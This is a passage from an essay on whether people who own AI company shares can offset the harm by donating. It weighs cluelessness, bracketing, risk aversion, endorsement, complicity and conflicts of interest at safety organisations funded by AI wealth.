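In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) uses maximality to argue that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. The choice looks easy because Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 to grant a wish to a seriously ill child, while the Against Malaria Foundation could, by a 2018 estimate, save a young child's life for about $4,500.

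His argument relies on the size of the future. By one estimate, lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Saving children affects population, economic growth and the environment, all of which could slightly raise or lower that risk. Even a tiny change in the risk would outweigh the lives the nets save directly. The wish is therefore the better option under some admissible probabilities, and under maximality that is enough to make it permissible.

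Mogensen doubts that this favours donors who try to reduce extinction risk directly, because nobody has good evidence that efforts to reduce the danger from AI succeed, and intuitive guesses about untested projects have often been wrong in other fields.

He admits that he can't prove the range of reasonable probabilities is wide enough, and relies on readers sharing his intuition that it is. He is also inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities. Many readers will be more confident that saving a child beats granting a wish than that maximality is correct, so they will reject the rule.

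A narrower rule, which permits an act only if it is best on at least one admissible probability, might exclude the wish. If nets do harm by increasing the population, family planning would do more good than either charity, and if they do harm in some other way, another charity would probably address that. Under this rule, a donor who fears that safety research speeds up AI development should fund something that slows it down rather than spend the money on something unrelated.

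### Effects nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni thinks the difficulty goes beyond weighing known arguments, because many consequences of an act have never occurred to anyone and people picture others only vaguely, such as "AI goes badly". He calls this unawareness. A donor who funded Christiano's early work in 2017 would probably not have thought to list the risk of a rush of investment in chatbots five years later.

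DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to think that a far better-informed version of herself would expect it to have better total consequences.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such reason, whether she uses exact numbers or an informal best guess.
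3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any act is that coarse.

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) concludes that nobody can justify preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds. It models a project to make AI safer and finds that the project does good under some reasonable estimates and harm under others.

A donor can't assume that unknown good and bad effects cancel out without a reason to think they are exactly balanced. DiGiovanni argues that people don't discover possibilities at random. They notice the ones that interest them or that their friends talk about, and it is unclear which way this skews the sample of effects they know about.

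A more serious objection is that unawareness affects every decision. Someone choosing a school for her child cannot foresee most of what will follow, but she can still choose well. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay in a 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, argues that it is unclear how much understanding is enough. DiGiovanni replies that a comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. He thinks this happens when people compare options by the good of the whole universe, because they know little about how it will develop and have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

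That reply is more convincing for effects on the whole universe than for effects over the next twenty years. A donor who wants to lower the risk to people now alive has a smaller but still hard problem. She can find out whether companies changed their practices after an incident investigation, and the people she wants to protect already exist.

Tremlett and Aldred, who organised the competition, offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or a solution (*Announcing*, 2026). The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, did not award the prize. These two judges have published work defending the problem, so the outcome is only weak evidence about whether a good answer exists.

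If nobody can tell whether a safety gift makes the world better overall, nobody can tell whether AI spending makes it worse either. A shareholder who cared only about total consequences would then have no reason to think her shares did harm, so she would owe nothing. DiGiovanni notes that his argument doesn't undermine other moral rules, such as being honest or compassionate. A shareholder who thinks she shouldn't put other people in danger still has a reason to act, based on her duty to those people rather than on an estimate of the total good.

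### Setting aside the unclear effects

Many people respond by ignoring the effects they can't judge and acting on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this response into a theory. It returns to the choice between bed nets and a wish, with illustrative scores. The nets do 10 units of good for one child, and the wish does 1 unit for another. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor funds the wish, and anywhere from 30% to 80% if she funds the nets.

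The wish then has an expected value of 6, while the value of the nets ranges from −60 to +15. Maximality permits either choice. If the donor brackets future generations, leaving them out because she can't tell which choice is better for them, the nets are better by 10 to 1.

It matters whether a donor brackets people one at a time. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit of benefit and also gives 10 units to either Bo or Cy, but nobody can put a probability on which. Option B gives 20 units to whichever of the two would have got nothing from A. Whoever benefits, A does 11 units of good in total and B does 20. But it is unclear which option is better for Bo or for Cy, so a donor who brackets each of them will consider only Ann and choose A. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups for which the answer is clear. Here that group is all three people, and B is better for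 them as a group. Impartial Partially (2026) nonetheless defends going person by person in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, arguing that reasons to help come from individual people.

Either version can rank options in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because each comparison leaves out different people. Someone with such preferences might pay for a series of swaps that left her worse off than she began. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first excluding any plan that is clearly worse overall than another available plan. They concede that their method may fail to recommend gathering information when it obviously should.

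The deeper difficulty is deciding what to put in the brackets. The units could be people, years or regions of space, and the answer may depend on which is used. DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the paper, still finds the way of grouping effects arbitrary.

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours causes with clear effects in the near future. It doesn't obviously favour AI safety, even for a donor who expects dangerous AI within ten years, because she doesn't know whether a safety project will speed up AI, and that doubt applies to people alive today as much as to their descendants. If she brackets everyone a safety gift might help or harm, she has no reason left to make it. For the same reason, she might have to bracket everyone her shares endanger.

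### Fear of making things worse

Some donors would hesitate even if they knew the probabilities. A gift with a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm has a positive expected value, but these donors don't want to risk making AI more dangerous themselves. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) calls this difference-making risk aversion, a dislike of risk in one's own contribution rather than of risk to the world.

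They argue that it conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two situations are equally likely. If the saver doesn't give, 100 people die in the first situation and nobody dies in the second. If she gives, nobody dies in the first and 99 of the same people die in the second. Her gift leaves the chance that nobody dies at 50% and reduces the deaths in the other outcome from 100 to 99. Anyone who cared only about those people would want her to give. She might still refuse, because there is a 50% chance that her gift will kill 99 people.

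The aversion can also defeat its own purpose when many people share it. Suppose each of 1,000 donors can make a gift that certainly does 1 unit of good, or a gift with a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If they all choose the certain gift, they do 1,000 units of good. If they all choose the risky one, and their gifts succeed or fail independently, they do about 2,000 units on average and have a more than 99.9% chance of doing more than 1,000.

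The effects of AI safety gifts may not be independent. If they all depend on whether slower AI is safer, the 1,000 donors will together do either 10,000 units of good or 10,000 units of harm. A donor could reasonably worry about that, but it is a risk to the world that would be the same whoever gave the money.

Aversion to doing harm also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which isn't obvious for an investor. Leaving her savings where they are supports some AI spending, even if it feels like doing nothing. If she refuses to donate because she might do harm, but keeps shares that probably do some, she is applying her caution only to the donation.

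Greaves and colleagues claim only that benevolence can't justify this aversion, and they leave open whether some other moral concern could. An offsetter has another concern, since she wants to avoid putting people at greater risk. But in the case of the 100 people, the gift raises nobody's chance of dying, so to justify refusing to give, she would have to hold that harm she causes counts for more than harm she prevents.

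### Harm done and good left undone

Many people do give more weight to harm they cause, and that affects how much an owner owes. If the saver gives such harm double weight, a gift that certainly works has to do $600 worth of good to make up for $300 of AI spending, so she must give $12 instead of $6. But any harm her gift did would also count double, so the gift is worth making only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of helping. Nearly all of the range from 0.4 to 0.7 falls below that. Weighting harm more heavily therefore strengthens the case for selling, because it requires a larger gift and makes any gift harder to justify.

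In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen show that this weighting can lead to the absurd conclusion that people should do as little as possible, because nearly everything they do indirectly causes some deaths and prevents others. Driving to the shops, for example, changes the timing of other people's lives, which changes who is born and what they do. Over centuries, one trip might cause 1,000 deaths that would not otherwise have happened and prevent 1,000 that would. The two numbers are equal in expectation, but if deaths caused count twice as much as deaths prevented, the trip is as bad as killing 500 people and saving nobody.

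Philosophers who want to keep the extra weight can say that such remote effects don't count as doing harm, because they come about through other people's free choices. That would help the saver, whose money affects AI spending only through the decisions of other investors and managers. MacAskill and Mogensen instead suggest that people who accept the extra weight should, in practice, do a great deal to benefit the long-term future, so that the expected good of their lives outweighs the harm. For an owner of AI shares, this is close to offsetting on a much larger scale, and it again requires her to know which gifts help.

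A middle position would give extra weight only to harm whose direction a person can foresee. It would excuse the drive to the shops, where each possible harm is matched by an equally plausible benefit. It would apply to the shares only if the saver has good reason to think that faster AI development is dangerous. In a comment on *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, DiGiovanni finds it intuitive that a person needs much less evidence to refrain from something that seems evil than to justify actively trying to do good. Most people don't think holding an index fund seems evil, but they might think so of working to defeat safety rules. Someone who owned part of a company that did little else would then have a reason to sell, even if she couldn't judge the total consequences.

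People can also disagree about whether keeping shares counts as doing harm or allowing it. The saver has already bought her fund and just hasn't sold it, which looks like allowing harm. But a person who turned on a tap and doesn't turn it off is still flooding the flat below. This comparison fits the employee better than the saver, because holding $5 million of stock has a larger effect and the employee knows which company it supports.

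### What the saver and the employee could do

The saver could give to safety work anyway. If she trusts her best estimate, she should give when it puts the chance that the work helps above 50%, and maximality at least permits her to. But she couldn't claim to have offset anything, since her donation increases the expected harm on some admissible probabilities. Incident investigations would again be the safest choice, because the doubts about them are narrower.

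#### Spreading gifts

People often split their donations among charities so that at least one donation does some good. Greaves and colleagues regard this as another form of difference-making risk aversion, because a small donor could usually give everything to the best charity without running into diminishing returns.

Imprecise credences give a better reason to split. Mogensen discusses the philosopher Adam Elga's puzzle about someone who may decline two bets that together guarantee a profit. Suppose one charity does $12 of good per dollar if slower AI is safer and $10 of harm if it isn't. A second charity does $10 of harm if slower AI is safer and $12 of good if it isn't. If the probability that slower is safer lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the first charity's expected value runs from −$1.20 to +$5.40, and the second's from +$3.20 to −$3.40. Maximality allows a donor to refuse both. But if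 she splits a dollar equally between them, she does $1 of good whether or not slower AI is safer.

Splitting a donation between two charities works only when they depend on opposite answers to the same question and each does more good if right than harm if wrong. If a dollar does $10 of good when the charity is right and $12 of harm when it is wrong, splitting the dollar evenly guarantees $1 of net harm. If the good and harm are equal, the donor is paying two groups to undo each other's work. Splitting between charities with unrelated weaknesses can't settle whether the donation helps or harms, because both may have less than a 50% chance of helping.

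#### Paying for evidence first

The employee has enough money to buy information. Suppose she plans to give $500,000 to a programme that does a dollar's worth of good or of harm for each dollar it receives, and p again lies between 0.4 and 0.7. She could spend $20,000 on a study first, and give the remaining $480,000 only if the study is favourable:

| Plan | Expected good if p = 0.4 | Expected good if p = 0.7 |
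|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | $0 | $0 |
| Give it all now | −$100,000 | +$200,000 |
| Buy a study that is right 80% of the time | +$96,000 | +$240,000 |
| Buy a study that is right 60% of the time | $0 | +$144,000 |

Buying the better study beats both keeping the money and giving it all now on every admissible probability, so even maximality requires her to buy it. Buying the weaker study doesn't beat both on every admissible probability, because its results would too often lead her to withhold a good gift.

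No study could show the saver with 80% reliability whether a programme makes AI safer in the long run. A study might come close to that reliability on a narrower question, such as whether a fellowship's graduates would have joined AI companies without it, or whether companies have built a research group's methods into their products. If most of her doubt about the sign comes from that question, the study is worth having. She can't afford to commission one for a $60 gift, but she could contribute to a fund that pays for such studies, or use results that others publish.

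#### Waiting

The employee loses little by waiting until her lock-up ends. After that, waiting makes sense only if she expects to learn something. By 2028 she might know how firmly California enforces its new law, or whether AI companies acted on the investigation at OpenAI, but she probably won't know whether slower AI development is safer.

Mogensen told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the best time to give depends on how unusual the present is. A donor should invest her money and wait if more important moments lie ahead, but spend it now if this is the decisive period. Most people who expect very powerful AI within a few years think it is, so waiting is hard for them to justify. DiGiovanni adds that a donor who saves her money to avoid acting on a guess is still guessing that she, or whoever spends it later, will use it well.

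She can wait without keeping the stake. She could sell her stock when the lock-up ends and hold the money in other investments while she decides.

#### Choosing a cause with a clearer sign

Bracketing favors charities whose direct effects are well measured. In the earlier illustration, the saver's shares caused about 0.024 expected deaths and the employee's stock caused four. At $4,500 for each child's life saved, the saver would need to give the malaria charity about $108 to prevent as many expected deaths as her shares caused, and the employee would need to give $18,000.

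These amounts are easy to afford, but the gift doesn't lower the risk from AI. It makes up for the stake in the eyes of someone who compares only total lives, if she brackets the long-term effects of both. Someone who thinks she owes protection to the people she endangers would see the gift as a good deed that doesn't make up for the stake, and she would do better to sell the shares first. The employee can easily sell and still make the gift, since the sale would leave her far more than $18,000 to give.

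## What a donation leaves in place: endorsement and conflicts of interest

Even if a donation cancelled all the AI spending that a stake supports, three complaints about keeping the stake could remain:

- **Endorsement.** By investing in a company, a person signals that she approves of it, and other people may join it or trust it as a result.
- **Complicity.** By knowingly taking a share of the profits from a wrong, a person takes part in it, even if it would have happened without her.
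- **Bias.** A person whose wealth depends on a company may judge it too kindly without noticing.

Premise 4, that nothing else is wrong with keeping the stake, holds only if all three complaints fail. They do not apply in the same way to the saver, whose index fund is a private matter, as to a famous early investor such as Tallinn. The employee's case is more serious than the saver's, especially if she is a safety researcher who helps decide whether her company's models are ready for release.

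### Wei Dai's refusal

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about the dangers of AI, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, at a $1 billion valuation. He did not want to signal that starting another AI company was a good idea, or that he expected Anthropic's leaders to be careful enough. Anthropic had invited several people known for worrying about AI, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit approval.

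Dai considered the kinder explanation that Anthropic wanted safety-minded investors to hold it to account. But as he remembers it, people like him would have invested through a separate company whose manager held all the votes. Anthropic said that start-ups often do this. Dai thought that was probably true, but it didn't reassure him.

Anthropic was worth about 1,500 times as much at its November offering as when he refused to invest. Even if later share issues had cut his gain by two-thirds, $10,000 would have become $5 million, and he could have given all of it to safety work.

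One person told Dai that he could have invested while saying publicly that he didn't endorse the company. Another thought this was unrealistic, because companies tend to shut critical investors out of later funding rounds. That person also believed that most of Anthropic's early staff joined because people who worried about AI safety seemed to approve of the company.

Tallinn did invest. He says that he too was concerned about signalling approval, and that he discussed it with Yudkowsky at the time. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he accepts that the difference may not be visible yet.

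Tallinn's reply works well against the claim that one refusal would have stopped Anthropic. It answers Dai less well, because an endorsement works by persuading individuals, and Tallinn can't observe which engineers would have stayed away without it. If an investor's name did bring in engineers, it sped up AI development in a way that pass-through doesn't measure. A donation doesn't withdraw the endorsement and may strengthen it, since people have more reason to trust a company if a well-known safety donor backs it.

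Public criticism addresses this harm more directly than a donation does. One of Tallinn's critics asked him to publish his concerns about a start-up before investing in it, so that engineers thinking of joining would know what to watch for.

None of this is a problem for the saver, who hasn't chosen any particular company and has no audience. The employee does endorse her company, but mainly by working there, and she would still be endorsing it after selling her stock. She can at least explain her decision, as Carlsmith (2025) did in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* when he joined the company to help design Claude's character.

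### Profiting from a wrong

Suppose a bank robber leaves some of the stolen money to a neighbour who had nothing to do with the robbery. Spending it wouldn't make the robbery any worse, but the neighbour ought to give it back, and paying for a guard at another bank wouldn't entitle him to keep it.

This complaint is about the profit, so the size of the harm doesn't determine what the owner should give up. A $6 donation might cancel the AI spending that the saver's shares support, but she still makes $3,000 if those shares gain 10%. Moskovitz and Tuna dealt with this problem more directly by moving their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit.

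The complaint also depends on the company doing something wrong. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". If Coxon is right, shareholders are profiting from a bet that other people never agreed to. Someone who thinks Anthropic makes AI safer will see no wrongdoing for shareholders to be complicit in.

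In a forum discussion about AI shares, one opponent of investing in AI companies thought that avoiding index funds went too far. He compared holding one to a vegan accepting letters from a postman who eats meat. The comparison is too generous, because people who hold index funds receive a share of Nvidia's profits, while the vegan receives none of the meat industry's. But they own a small part of hundreds of companies, and it would be hard to save for retirement without profiting from anybody's wrongdoing. The objection to investing is much stronger against an early investor whose money helped to start an AI company. It also applies to employees, who contribute their work as well as holding stock.

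### How a stake can bias its owner

*SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to planning medical trials, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement. Owning stock is one of its examples. By this definition, a person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong.

The risk depends on how much money is involved and what decisions the person makes. If a new safety law cut the price of AI shares by 20%, the saver would lose $6,000 and the employee would lose $1 million. The saver's opinion of the law matters very little, but the employee may have to advise her company on whether to delay a model.

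When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees pressed for his return. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, attributes their support for him to their financial interest in OpenAI's for-profit business. They may also have liked Altman, or thought the board had explained itself badly, so the episode doesn't show how much the money mattered.

#### Evidence from medicine

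Medical journals ask authors to declare their financial ties, which makes it possible to compare researchers with and without them. The SPIRIT guide cites a study of 190 randomised trials, in which trials with declared conflicts had more positive results.

*Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* examined non-randomised studies of drugs for inflammatory bowel disease. These studies compared patients on different treatments after matching them on other characteristics. Studies with positive results were 2.34 times as likely as neutral ones to include authors with conflicts of interest (95% confidence interval 1.71 to 3.21).

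Nine of the studies favoured one product over another. Their authors had received an average of about $9,200 from the maker of the favoured product and $5,400 from the maker of its rival. If companies were simply buying good results, authors should favour whichever company paid them more. The difference in payments could easily be due to chance, but with only nine studies, a real difference would be easy to miss.

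Another way to look for bias is to check whether researchers change a trial's main outcome after it starts, perhaps to report a more flattering one. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* looked for this in cancer trials. After adjustment for other features of the trials, the odds of a switch were 1.22 times as high when an author had a conflict of interest, but the confidence interval ran from 0.41 to 3.65, so the true effect could be large in either direction. The odds of a switch in company-funded trials were about a fifth of those in nonprofit-funded trials.

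None of these comparisons can separate bias from selection. Companies may hire researchers who already believe in a drug, and they may pay for trials of the most promising drugs. *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* adds that company-funded trials in leading journals may be the first big tests of a new treatment, and early positive trials tend to find larger effects than later ones. Similarly, the employee might have joined her company because she already trusted it, in which case the stock didn't create her trust.

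The medical evidence gives some reason to expect that owning AI stock would bias someone's judgment, but it can't be used to estimate by how much. The bias could well be larger than in medicine, because judging whether a safety charity does more good than harm involves no written plan or result that others can check, as a drug trial does.

### Which charities an owner may avoid

A donor with AI stock loses money if her gift helps to stop AI development. Suppose a pause would halve the price of AI shares, and each $1 million given to a campaign for a pause raises the chance of one by 0.01 percentage points. A donor with $5 million in AI stock who gave $1 million to the campaign would lower the expected value of her stock by only $250.

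Anthropic's co-founders have a far stronger incentive. Their pledge to give away 80% of their equity implies an average holding of about $29 billion each at the 3 December price. On the same assumptions, a co-founder who gave $100 million to the campaign would lower the expected value of that holding by about $145 million. If the co-founder kept the pledge, the charities due to receive the money would bear four-fifths of the loss.

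The employee's $250 is too small to explain much of her giving. If her stock does influence her giving, it probably does so by making her want to believe that her company is doing good. That wish would give her a reason to prefer research the company can use over a campaign against it, whatever her gift does to the share price.

Giving up the personal profit doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. In the same discussion of AI shares, someone suggested holding them in a donor-advised fund, an account that can only pay out to charity. The opponent of AI investing replied that a donor who hopes to give away a billion dollars still wants the shares to rise, and so has a reason not to support stopping AI.

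Critics think this is already happening. Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, will receive little of the money from Anthropic's stock. It quotes a forum user who expects donors from the AI industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has argued for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down.

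People who own no AI stock can also reach that position. Christiano's doubts about slowing down early are based on when safety research is most useful, and many donors think a campaign for a pause would fail. A donor's decision not to fund PauseAI is therefore weak evidence of bias. It would be stronger evidence if donors began to fund such groups after selling their AI stock.

### Safety groups that depend on AI wealth

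The same problem affects the organisations that receive the money. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in an interview that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings could lead to about $40 billion a year of new philanthropy (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The figure builds on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the listings would create $370 billion of charitable assets, and assumes donors spend 10% of them each year. If they spent 5%, the total would be under $20 billion a year.

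Berger noted that $40 billion is less than a tenth of American giving, and most of it may go to causes such as global health. But AI safety is a small field. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's funding for alignment-focused safety research at $336 million. One per cent of the new $40 billion would exceed that in a single year.

A safety group that relies on gifts of an AI company's stock depends on that company's share price. If half of a $20 million budget comes from Anthropic's staff and the share price halves, the group may lose $5 million. A damaging report about Anthropic could cause such a fall. The group can sell donated shares as soon as they arrive, but it will still hope for more next year. Stan describes a general pattern in which outside scrutiny of AI companies comes to depend on what those companies are worth.

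Relying on one source of wealth has hurt safety groups before. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, some lost grants they had counted on from it or had to return money they had already received. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody could claw back gifts of Anthropic stock this way, because Anthropic's staff earned the stock legitimately. A crash could still stop new gifts.

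The conflict of interest is most serious for organisations that check AI companies' work. Anthropic's safety policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review it. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same concern about employees paying for oversight of their own employer.

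Nonprofits have dealt with this differently. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' staff. Even a strict policy may not cover money that passes through an intermediary. If Anthropic's employees gave to Coefficient and Coefficient funded a tester, the tester would depend on those employees without receiving money from them directly.

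Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He also argues that Redwood Research could not exist without philanthropy, and that government safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. A safety group that refused all money made from AI might have to do much less. METR has at least reported embarrassing incidents at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI.

Williams (2026) made a broader criticism in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, the day after Anthropic priced its offering. He argues that effective altruists are too close to the AI industry to stop it and too willing to let AI systems take over humanity's future. He wants humanists to lead instead. More varied funding would help with the ties to industry but not with the second criticism, which concerns what effective altruists value and would still apply if they all sold their shares.

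### Concern among people without a stake

Some critics go further and suspect that AI companies invented the danger to make their products sound impressive or to get regulators to ban their competitors. Alexander replies that experts without company ties are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large conferences. More than half put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He also points out Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

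Some of the strongest warnings have come from people who were willing to give up money to make them. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

This evidence makes it very unlikely that share ownership produced the concern, but it does much less to answer the worry about donations. Two people can agree on a 10% chance of catastrophe while one favours a ban and the other better testing, and a financial stake could influence that choice without changing either person's estimate. Kokotajlo's case even supports the worry, since others in his position may have signed and kept quiet.

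### Comparing the remedies

An owner who takes these complaints seriously has several options:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Future profit and much of the bias | Past profit and past endorsement | Tax, and any gains she would have given away |
| Disclosing the stake | Other people can allow for her bias | The bias itself | Some privacy |
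| Recusal, or staying out of a decision | Her bias no longer affects that decision | Profit and endorsement | Colleagues lose her knowledge |
| Letting others choose the charity | Bias in her giving | Profit, endorsement and bias at work | Less control over the money |
| Voting her shares for safer policies | Some of the complicity, because she opposes the wrong | Profit and bias | Time, usually for little influence |

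Selling her AI investments does the most to remove a saver's endorsement and conflict of interest, but it could be costly if AI transforms the economy. By Bianco's broad count, companies outside AI make up about 51% of the S&P 500. If that share fell to 10% because AI shares rose faster, a saver who owned only the other companies would end up with about a fifth of what the index would have given her. Choosing what to sell also takes some care, since one fund that leaves out technology companies still holds Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Tesla. Because her endorsement and her influence are both negligible, she has little reason to pay much to fix either problem.

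Disclosing a conflict of interest takes little effort and is worth doing for anyone who writes about AI or advises on it, but readers still can't tell how far to discount what that person says. Transformer disclosed in an article that discussed Coefficient at length that Coefficient is its main funder. Readers can therefore read the article more carefully, but they still don't know what an independent journalist would have written.

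Recusal works well when somebody without a stake can take over. At an AI company, the colleague who takes over from the employee probably owns stock too, so a decision about releasing a model may need outside reviewers. Voting is even weaker, because if every Anthropic share carried one vote, the employee's $5 million stake would give her about one in every 440,000 votes, and the saver has no vote.

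Letting someone else choose the charity helps only if that person doesn't share the donor's financial interests. Coefficient invites donors who give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, but an Anthropic employee who did so would be relying on an organisation whose founders also invested in Anthropic. She could instead have two advisers who own no AI stock each direct half of the money, choosing one who wants a pause in AI development and one who doesn't, but she would lose some expertise. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has criticised effective altruism, would like Anthropic's employees to spend their money on improving their own industry, because they understand it better than anyone.

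Until her lock-up ends, the employee can disclose her stock, stay out of decisions that would move its price, and write down which charities she would support if she owned none of it. If the list changes after she sells, she will have learned something about her own bias.
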